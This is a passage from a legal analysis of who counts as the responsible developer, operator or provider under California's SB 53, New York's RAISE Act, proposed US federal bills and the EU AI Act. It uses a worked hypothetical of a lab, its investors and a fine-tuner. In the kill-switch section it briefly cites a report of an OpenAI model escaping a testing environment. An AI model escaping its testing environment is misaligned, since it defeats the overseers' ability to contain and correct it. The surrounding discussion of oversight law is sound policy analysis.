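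The word "initiated" could cover someone other than L. It probably doesn't cover the cloud company C, which ran the processors, because L decided to start the training. But if executives of the investor I ordered the run, set its budget and approved the design, the state could argue that I initiated the training and is a frontier developer in its own right. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Bestfoods*, where it asked what the parent company had done at the chemical plant, not how much of the subsidiary it owned.

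### Whose revenue counts as L's?

L has revenue of $300 million, so it becomes a large frontier developer if its affiliates together bring in more than $200 million. Company I, with $100 billion, would be more than enough, but a much smaller company could be enough too. Suppose the foundation N, which appoints most of L's board, has almost no income but also appoints the board of a publishing company with revenue of $250 million. If appointing a board amounts to control, L and the publisher are under common control. Their combined revenue of $550 million makes L a large frontier developer, even though the publisher has nothing to do with AI.

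The definition also covers control "through one or more intermediaries", which has the same effect as the recursive rule in the previous section. If the holding company H controlled I, which controlled L, H's revenue would count towards L's total too.

Other California statutes do define control. The Corporations Code, which uses nearly the same wording for affiliates as SB 53, defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. For a few provisions, it instead requires more than half of the voting power. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, control means more than half the votes in a class of shares, control over the election of most directors, or the power to exercise a controlling influence over management. Each definition applies to its own statute, so none settles what control means in SB 53.

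| Test borrowed from another statute | Does I control L with 30% of the votes? | Does N control L by appointing most of its board? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes | No | No |
| Power to direct management and policies | Only if its votes decide matters in practice | Probably |
| The privacy law's three alternatives | Only if it has a controlling influence | Yes |

If the test is more than half the votes, L is a small developer. Under either of the other two tests, N's position alone probably makes L large, because the publisher's revenue would then count toward L's total. After *Darden*, a judge would probably look for an established legal meaning, and the strongest candidate is power over management and policies. Both the Corporations Code and SEC Rule 405, a federal securities rule, pair that test with the affiliate wording. But this is a prediction, and L's lawyers would have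 to advise the company before any court had ruled.

The timing of control can also matter. Suppose I buys a majority of L's votes in June 2027. Under SB 53, whether L is large depends on the revenue it had "together with its affiliates" in the preceding calendar year, and this definition can be read two ways. If it counts the previous year's revenue of current affiliates, L becomes large on the day of the purchase. If it counts only companies that were affiliates during that previous year, L stays small until January 2028.

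Short summaries of these laws tend to omit affiliates. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and The Paypers describe the $500 million threshold as if it applied only to the developer's own revenue. A manager at L who relied on either would conclude that L was safely below the threshold.

### Does the original training count towards F's total?

Firm F used 2 x 10^25 operations for its own fine-tuning, so it passes the threshold only if L's training also counts, which brings the total to 1.4 x 10^26. Under SB 53, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

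The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California’s SB 53*, reads this as a cumulative count of the compute used in the initial training and everything after it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also says the statute seems to require a cumulative count. The wording partly supports this reading because it mentions the original training run without requiring the fine-tuner to have carried it out.

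There is also a good argument that F's version is a frontier model, because 1.4 x 10^26 operations went into it, but that F is not a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use", and F has used only 2 x 10^25 operations. The reference to the original run would still have a purpose, because it stops L from treating each round of work on its own model as a separate, smaller project. A supporter of the cumulative count could reply that the Act measures a person's compute against "technical specifications" that include the counting rule.

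The phrase "the developer" may also make the definition circular. If it means "frontier developer", a reader has to know who the frontier developer is to count the operations, but has to count the operations to know who the frontier developer is. If we assume that F is one, its fine-tuning and the original run both count, and F qualifies. If we assume that it isn't, its fine-tuning does not count and F does not qualify. Both assumptions are consistent, as they were for Plato in the philosophers' example. A court can avoid the circularity by reading "the developer" in its ordinary sense, as whoever did the work, but it would still have to decide whether L's operations count towards F's total.

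The answer affects many ordinary businesses, because developers often build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Curl's example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, a cumulative count might make it a frontier developer, even though advancing AI isn't part of its business. It would then be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is above $500 million. L, which trained a frontier model from scratch, might remain in the lighter category because it earns less.

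Airbnb might also be unable to find out whether the law applied to it. According to Curl, Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither a company that fine-tunes the model nor a regulator can calculate the total. The 10^26 threshold is still an outside criterion, but applying it requires a figure held by Alibaba, which has no duty to the fine-tuner. F is better placed because SB 53 requires L to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and F can infer from the report that L's training passed the threshold.

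Counting only a company's own work would create a different gap. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as companies that could offer models at or near the frontier by fine-tuning open-weight ones, with little oversight. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a similar gap because the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less compute. Unless the teacher's compute counts towards the student's total, a developer could train a large model, distil it, and release only a student below the threshold. The developer would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but the released student would not be a frontier model.

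As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but applying the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. He concedes that this has its own ambiguities. It would exempt Airbnb, but it would replace a dispute over how to count compute with one over what business a company is in. It could also treat identical fine-tuned models differently because one belongs to a bank and the other to a software firm.

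Covering too many fine-tuners does less harm if they are small. New York's Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires an ordinary frontier developer's transparency report to give its website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. The developer can put these in a document it already publishes, such as a model card, which F could do in an afternoon. A large frontier developer also has to assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results, which would be a heavy burden for a company that had only fine-tuned a chatbot to answer questions about bookings.

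### How SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning and shutdown

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, used a recursive definition instead of the cumulative count. It would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning itself passed a separate minimum of 3 x 10^25 operations and $10 million.

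Suppose L's model cost $150 million to train and the bill therefore covered it. F's work was below the minimum, but if another firm, G, had fine-tuned L's model with 4 x 10^25 operations for $15 million, the bill would have covered G's version too. Anyone who then fine-tuned G's version with as much compute and money would have produced another covered model. Each firm would have compared its own compute and spending with fixed figures, and would have needed to learn from its predecessor only whether the earlier model was covered.

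A fixed minimum has weaknesses too. If ten different firms successively fine-tuned L with 2 x 10^25 operations each, they would together add more compute than L's original training used, but none would reach the minimum. A small amount of fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. A fixed minimum would still have suited Airbnb much better than a cumulative count. The EU also sets a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model.

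The bill also required "kill-switch" mechanisms, which Lawfare lists alongside outside audits and liability for catastrophic harm. The shutdown duty applied to training runs, covered models and their derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. L would therefore have had to be able to shut down F's version if L hosted it, but probably not if F had copied the weights to its own machines.

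The bill left "controlled" undefined, and contracts could have made it hard to apply. Suppose F runs its own copy under a contract that requires it to delete the weights whenever L asks. L has a legal right to stop the copy but no technical means of doing so. If that right counts as control, L must plan how to shut down a machine it can't access, but if control requires technical means, L could avoid part of the duty by handing over copies instead of hosting them.

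Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it would impose a blanket restriction on frontier AI, and then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations. SB 53, which followed in 2025, requires disclosure instead. The shutdown question may return in New York, where Governor Hochul has said the state could also require a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a rule would have to specify which copies of a model it covered.

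### How New York's definition changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally made "large developers" responsible. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, or one produced by distillation for more than $5 million.

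Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

On the question of control, the older test was in one respect more specific. As Mondaq describes it, that test depended on the company's own spending, so L could have applied it without knowing whether I or N controlled L. The present test depends on the revenue of affiliates, and therefore on the undefined word "controlling". The amended definitions also omit distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model for $6 million could have met the old definition of a frontier model, but the new definition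 covers it only if the teacher model's compute counts.

New York improved on California by defining "person", which includes companies, partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Suppose L and G each contribute 6 x 10^25 operations to one model. Each might argue in California that it used too little compute to be a frontier developer, but in New York the two together are a person that used 1.2 x 10^26. The definition doesn't specify which of them should publish the transparency report, so they would have to agree or both publish one. It also lists only nongovernmental organisations, which suggests that a government laboratory is outside the Act.

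The Act applies to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. L could be based in Texas and still have duties if F runs L's model on servers in Albany. The Act exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. A university laboratory would lose the exemption for work it moved into a commercial company.

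The Act also does not make L responsible for every harm its model causes. It gives injured people no right to sue, and it expressly lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. F could therefore be to blame for an accident while L remained responsible for its own reports and for following its safety framework.

### Who appears in New York's disclosure statement

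Section 1428 of the Act, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), comes closest to licensing. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The developer does not need the office to approve the statement, so the section is a registration requirement under the definitions used here.

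The statement must identify the developer's owners. If the developer or its "ultimate parent" is a private company, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. If "such owner or the ultimate parent" is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of 50% or more. The Act defines neither quoted phrase.

| Situation | Which list applies | Is I listed? | Is N listed? |
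|---|---|---|---|
| L is private and has no parent; I holds 30% | Owners of 5% or more | Yes | No, because it owns no shares |
| L is publicly traded and has no parent; I holds 30% | Owners of 50% or more | No | No |
| L is private; its parent I is publicly traded and holds 60% | Both, on a literal reading | Yes | No |

A private laboratory, L, that belongs to a publicly traded parent meets both conditions. Someone who owns 10% of L would then have to appear on one list but not the other. L would be safest filing the longer list, but it could argue that the legislature meant to spare publicly traded groups from tracing small holdings.

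"Such owner" is harder to interpret, because the passage mentions no owner before it. It may mean the developer, in which case L reports its own former 5% holders from the past five years and, if publicly traded, files the 50% list. It may instead mean a shareholder on the first list. L would then have to report people who used to own 5% of I, and I, if publicly traded, would have to file a list of L's majority owners. The first reading is much more likely, because the passage opens by describing what a developer's statement must contain. But the second would put a filing duty on an investor, and a company should not have to infer such a duty from a drafting error.

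The Act doesn't define "beneficially own" either. Suppose H holds 70% of I, I holds 60% of L, and the 50% list applies. Multiplying the two stakes gives H a 42% interest in L, which is too small to list. If H instead counts as owning everything held by a company it controls, its interest is 60%, and H belongs on the list.

The ownership lists also record ownership, while the affiliate test depends on control. N chooses L's directors but owns none of L, so L's statement would omit N even if N's revenue were what made L large, but it would include a shareholder with 6% and no influence. The oversight office therefore cannot use the lists to check whether L has added up the right companies' revenue.

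Companies have to decide for themselves whether to file. The office must publish a list of large frontier developers, but the list is not a designation because it includes only companies that have already filed. If L decides that it has no affiliates and does not file, nobody rules on whether it is right until the state brings a case. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessments. A full year's delay would cost L $365,000 before assessments, about an eighth of one per cent of its revenue. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that did not register.

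The penalty clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required disclosure, but the Act defines large developers, not large models. Read literally, the clause might cover C, which operates the machines, or F, which deploys its own version. But the daily fine is for each day that "the entity fails to file a disclosure as required", and only a large frontier developer has to file. A court would probably treat "large frontier model" as a drafting error and read it as "a large frontier developer's model".

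### What the New York office could settle

The amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could define what share of votes or power over the board makes a company an affiliate, and it could require the disclosure statement to name every affiliate whose revenue L has counted. Section 1428 already requires the statement to contain whatever information the office asks for. *Loper Bright* would not govern how much weight such a rule carried, because it concerned federal agencies and federal courts.

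The department could borrow a test from New York's insurance law, which it also enforces and which presumes that anyone with 10% of an insurer's votes controls it. Under a similar presumption for AI companies, I's 30% would make L large unless L showed that I had no real power over it. This test would be easy to apply, but it would also cover laboratories whose investors were entirely passive.

In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at DIGIT, the office that administers the Act. The state has since opened the registration portal, and the department has issued some filing guidance, including a deadline of 30 days after each quarter for summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. *New York RAISE Act: 2027 Requirements and Compliance Guide*, published in the National Law Review, advises developers to write a memorandum recording their compute,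 their affiliates' revenue and their connections with New York. It gives no test for who is an affiliate and says only that fine-tuning requires "closer assessment", so a company in F's position cannot learn from it how the state will treat its case.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements, apart from the audits, as similar to California's. A developer active in all three states will have to decide separately whether each law covers it, and the answers may differ even where the wording is similar. For example, a New York rule might treat N as L's controller while a California court required a majority of votes. New York would then require a disclosure statement and a safety framework from L, while California would require only a transparency report and notice of any critical safety incident. The deadline for such notice is 72 hours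 in New York and 15 days in California.

### Can a company tell in advance that a law covers it?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. This power is narrower than Curl describes, who writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model. From 2028, New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any changes to the Act that it recommends.

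In its review, the California department must consider whether a person can determine, before training or deploying a model, that the law will apply, how complicated that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A company that trains its own model, such as L, should be able to tell in advance whether it will cross the compute threshold, because it has to plan how much compute to rent. Verification is harder for outsiders. C's billing records could support an estimate of L's total, but the public has no access to them.

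The revenue threshold is also partly predictable, since L knows by January what it earned the year before. But it may not know what its affiliates earned if they are private companies, and it can't force a minority investor to open its accounts. The problem is worst when the law doesn't make clear whether I controls L. If I denies control and refuses to disclose its revenue, L must decide on its own whether to file as a large developer.

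California could remove part of this uncertainty with short amendments. With a numerical test for control, such as a stated share of votes or the right to appoint most directors, L would know whose accounts it needed. For F, the Legislature could state whether the original run counts and set a minimum amount of fine-tuning, as SB 1047 did. It could also require L to tell recipients of its weights how much compute went into them. Airbnb would still have to estimate the compute used for Qwen unless that duty also applied to Alibaba, so a minimum based on the fine-tuner's own work would help Airbnb more than a right to information.

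## How would federal licensing, audit and shutdown rules choose the responsible company?

California and New York leave some questions open, including when an investor controls a laboratory. Congress could settle them nationally, but the main bills of 2025 and 2026 don't. Two House bills use "controls" without defining it, and a Senate bill has no rule for corporate groups. The bills also differ on whether to regulate the company that trained a model, the company that sells access to it, or both.

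### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines a "frontier developer" much as the state laws do, as an entity that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on money, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months for the developer and its affiliates together.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
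|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also follow a published safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

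Only the verification organisations would need a licence, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue. Laboratory L would not need approval to train or release a model. If it were a large developer and failed to register, it would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Each breach of the reporting or audit duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The sponsors' June discussion draft used only a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The July bill's spending test suits an industry in which laboratories spend heavily before they earn much. L, with revenue of $300 million a year, would have been below the June threshold but would be a large developer under the July bill if it had spent $1 billion over three years. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests,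 so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier unless its affiliates had more than $50 million of revenue.

Firm F, which added 2 x 10^25 operations to L's model, is more likely to be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act than under California's SB 53. F's argument in California depends on SB 53's reference to the compute "the person has used, or intends to use", which the FRONTIER Act omits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also describes the compute count as the original run plus any later substantial modification. F could still argue that it modified a frontier model and did not train one.

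The omission may also help L. California covers L from the first day of a planned frontier run, but the federal bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with compute above the threshold, so L might have no federal duties until its run passed that point.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The bill also requires each threshold to be at the level that best captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations dangerous, meeting that requirement would mean lowering the compute threshold, which the bill forbids. The rulemaking powers, which Trahan's office calls "narrow", also do not let the Under Secretary define control. After *Loper Bright*, courts would have to decide whether investor I controls L with 30% of its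 votes.

### Does the affiliate clause reach a direct parent?

California's affiliate clause covers both direct control and control through intermediaries. The FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary. It defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by another entity "through such intermediary", or is under common control with another entity "through such intermediary".

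Suppose L spends $250 million a year on AI development, or $750 million over three years, and I spends $12 billion on its own AI work over the same period. Suppose also that I has raised its stake to 60% of L's votes, which would count as control under almost any test.

| How I holds its 60% | Is I an affiliate of L on a literal reading? | L's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | No | Frontier developer |
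| Through J, a company that I wholly owns | Yes | Very large frontier developer |

Company I has the same power over L in both cases. It could move L down two tiers by dissolving J and holding the shares itself. J would not be an affiliate in either case, because it holds L's shares directly.

Sister companies are harder to classify. Suppose the foundation N appoints the boards of both L and another laboratory. N is the source of the control, whereas an intermediary is more naturally a company through which somebody else exercises control. Still, one could call N an intermediary because it connects the two laboratories.

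A court might treat the wording as a drafting error, because there is no obvious reason to count a grandparent company and ignore a parent, and the sponsors' summary mentions no such exception. A court could also call L's board the intermediary, because shareholders act through the directors they elect. But then every parent company would use an intermediary, which would make the reference to one redundant.

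However, judges usually apply a definition as Congress wrote it, even when the result is odd. This definition also helps determine who must obey an emergency order, and wilfully violating one carries up to ten years in prison. Courts tend to resolve real doubts about criminal provisions in the defendant's favour. Congress could avoid the argument by writing "directly or through an intermediary", but it would still have to explain what "controls" means.

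An acquisition could change L's duties quickly. The bill applies its money tests on the first day of every month, so if L came under I's control through J in June, three years of I's spending might count towards L's total on 1 July. Once the Act's initial deadlines had passed, L would have 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire its auditors.

The registration rules closely follow New York's, including the lists of 5% and 50% owners. The federal drafters replaced New York's puzzling phrase "such owner" with a reference to the developer. But they left "ultimate parent" undefined, and a private laboratory with a publicly traded parent still falls under both lists.

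### A shutdown duty for operators

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a company that never trained a model could be the responsible party. A "covered entity" has to meet three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or something similar.
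- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at the prevailing cloud price. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the duties as falling on developers, but training a model is not one of the conditions.

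A covered entity would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the entity to take such steps after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

The revenue test fits its purpose better than California's because it counts only revenue from the technology. I's $100 billion from other business would not make L a covered entity. But suppose L earned $300 million from its model and I's sales of the model inside its own products brought in another $250 million. The total would pass the threshold if L were under I's control. The bill's affiliate clause covers an entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" another, so it plainly includes a direct parent. It doesn't mention intermediaries, but a court would probably hold that a company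 that controls I also controls whatever I controls.

These conditions would apply only until the Secretary changed them. Within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, the Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule. The Secretary would have to consider factors including the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance national-security capabilities, and how companies make model weights available. This is an express delegation of the kind that *Loper Bright* preserved. The Secretary could use it to set a percentage threshold for control or to replace the revenue test. Companies near the boundary would have to check every year whether the law still applied to them.

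The bill exempts an entity that operates a covered technology, or offers it to others, for personal, academic or non-commercial use only. A business that runs another company's model commercially is not exempt. If F hosted its version of L's model for paying customers and earned $500 million from it, F would be a covered entity. A university that ran the same weights for its researchers would be exempt, but even without the exemption it would not be covered, because it would not meet the revenue test. The exemption matters mainly because the Secretary's yearly rules could not override it.

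Regulating operators avoids a difficulty in SB 1047, which tied the shutdown duty to copies that the developer "controlled". When F runs its own copy of the weights, the duty would fall on F, the company that can stop it. If a court read "operate" as *Bestfoods* did, cloud company C would probably not be an operator just because it rented machines to L. C could become one by selling access to L's model on its own platform.

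The bill is less clear when F builds a product that sends each request to L's machines. If both companies earn enough from the model, both may be covered entities, but F can stop only its own product. The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" but doesn't explain what makes a technology one company's rather than another's. A laboratory that kept a model only for its own use would have no duty under the bill, although Lieu's office cites an OpenAI model's escape from a testing environment as a reason for it.

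### Testing before release, and Anthropic's draft

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who performed them. It has no revenue test or affiliate clause. L is covered whatever its revenue. F is covered if its fine-tuning "substantially modifies" the system, a phrase the bill does not define. I is not covered merely as a shareholder, because shareholders do not own the company's assets.

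The word "owns" would also cover a company, B, that bought L's finished model outright. The FRONTIER Act may not cover B, because B has trained nothing and so is not a frontier developer. But the bill uses a separate definition, "artificial intelligence developer", to determine which state laws it would displace, and that definition includes owners. The July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on B while imposing none of its own.

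Under the Senate bill, each covered developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which over a year would exceed L's revenue. This comes close to licensing, but the developer would only have to take part, because the department would report on the tests and the bill sets no pass mark. The ban on deployment begins "No person may deploy", but the bill defines deployment as something a covered developer does, so C could resell access to L's model without deploying it.

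Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) connects it to a framework that the company published in June. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. It would therefore cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has no sales, whereas the House bill leaves such a laboratory in its lowest tier.

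The draft is not public, and Baker Botts mentions no rule for affiliates. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to present a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Anthropic has an interest in such limits because the department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June.

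The three published bills would treat the parties in the example as follows.

| Party | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, which trained the model | Yes; its tier may depend on affiliates | Only with $500 million of revenue from the model, affiliates included | Yes |
| F, which fine-tuned it | Possibly | Only with the same revenue from the model | Yes, if the modification was substantial |
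| C, which rents out the chips | No | Probably not | No |
| I and N, which may control L | Not as L's parents, but their figures may count towards L's | Not as L's parents, but their revenue from the model may count | No |

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January must be reintroduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

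Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her 19 November outline would leave more protective state laws in force, and that she had not released a full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day in July. As of June 2026, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not advanced since its referral to committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Anthropic's text was an early draft in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican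 holds the White House.

### Regulating companies instead of models

All three published bills start from the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a mistake. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and from giving it more time to work on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047.

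Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and a law would have to specify whether that compute counts. It would also have to address failed runs that developers restart from an earlier point and models that keep learning after release. States with the same threshold could answer these questions differently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers don't come from any one model. A laboratory might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely change like this after leaving the factory, so regulating them one at a time makes more sense. Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a modified model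 becomes a new one. A developer could report at fixed intervals on major new capabilities it had found in any of its models.

The sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It has no clause that combines the spending of affiliates. L could therefore divide $1.2 billion of work among three companies that each spent $400 million, and the statute would cover none of them.

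Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply that the law already has ways to deal with such manoeuvres, including piercing the corporate veil, combining related companies in bankruptcy, the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law and the common-control tests in banking. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

Veil piercing works well against a sham, but many corporate groups have honest reasons for their structure. I may hold its shares in L as an ordinary investment, and N may appoint L's board because the founders wanted a charity in charge. Veil piercing would probably leave L, I and N separate, because neither arrangement is an abuse. A common-control test could join them without a finding of bad faith. A legislature should therefore choose among these doctrines in the statute, so that L knows its position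 before a dispute reaches court.

A company-based trigger also has to describe the technology. Accountants would have to decide which spending on salaries and chips counted as "covered" research, which the sample text defines partly by the aim of matching human reasoning. But they could work from the company's own books, and the list of companies that spend $1 billion changes more slowly than training methods do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their trigger would miss smaller firms if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop. They also accept that combining model and company tests could be a sensible intermediate step, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers combine the two.

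### Does naming a company avoid the problem?

The executive branch can act against a particular model or company without a general definition of who is responsible. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. President Trump had signed the order that disclaims mandatory licensing only ten days earlier. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

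The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it accepts that no single step created one. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration acted in secret and without clear legal limits, which could allow a president to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

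The administration says the framework is voluntary, in line with the disclaimer in the June order. In its March legislative proposals, the White House sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports. A defender of the administration could add that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that the controls on Anthropic came from export law, not the framework.

No published rule forbids L from releasing a model without approval, so this is not strictly a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress has good evidence of pressure, since OpenAI had planned an open launch and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". Two episodes are weaker evidence of a settled system, particularly while the framework, including the standard a model has to meet, remains secret.

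It is less clear who Commerce addressed the June controls to. The Center for American Progress describes them in one place as applied to the models and in another as imposed on Anthropic. Lieu's office writes that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the systems down, but doesn't name a recipient. The difference could matter to a cloud company that hosted the models, because a control on the models might bind any company able to supply them, while an order to Anthropic might bind only Anthropic.

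A company named in an order at least knows that it must obey. The law must still specify whom an official may name and who else is bound, as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act illustrate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground by any other means. Commerce therefore could not use export controls for that purpose, though it might still use them for a different one.

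Each order must identify a frontier developer, so F could challenge an order against it by arguing that fine-tuning did not make it a frontier developer. An order against L would also bind L's affiliates, which again raises the questions of what the undefined word "controls" means and whether a direct parent counts as an affiliate. But holding L's shares directly would not protect I if it knew of the order and helped L defy it, because the bill also binds anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer.

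An order against L's model would also cover F's modified copy, because the bill applies such orders to any model made by modifying the original weights. But the order might not bind F itself, since F is not L's affiliate and may not be acting in concert with L if it runs its copy without L's help. The Secretary would then have to name F as well, which is possible only if F is itself a frontier developer.

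## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act once others have modified a model?

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most advanced models, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. American laws and bills leave it unclear whether firm F's fine-tuning makes F responsible for its version of L's model. The European Commission has published a numerical test for this question, though it doesn't bind the courts.

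### What a provider does

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. It need not charge for the model. Because public authorities count, a government laboratory can be a provider, whereas New York's Act seems to leave such laboratories out.

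The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these words. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. If F pays L to build a model on F's behalf and F then markets it, F is the provider. If L builds a model on its own account and supplies it to F, L is the provider, even if F includes the model in a product under F's brand. If L uploads its model to a repository that cloud company C runs, L is still the provider.

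All of these are acts, so L needs no licence or official recognition to be a provider, and nobody becomes one by holding L's shares. In California, investor I might be a frontier developer if its executives ordered L's training run. To be a provider under the EU definition, the investor would also have to place the model on the market under its own name. The Act differs here from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

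### Where the definition leads

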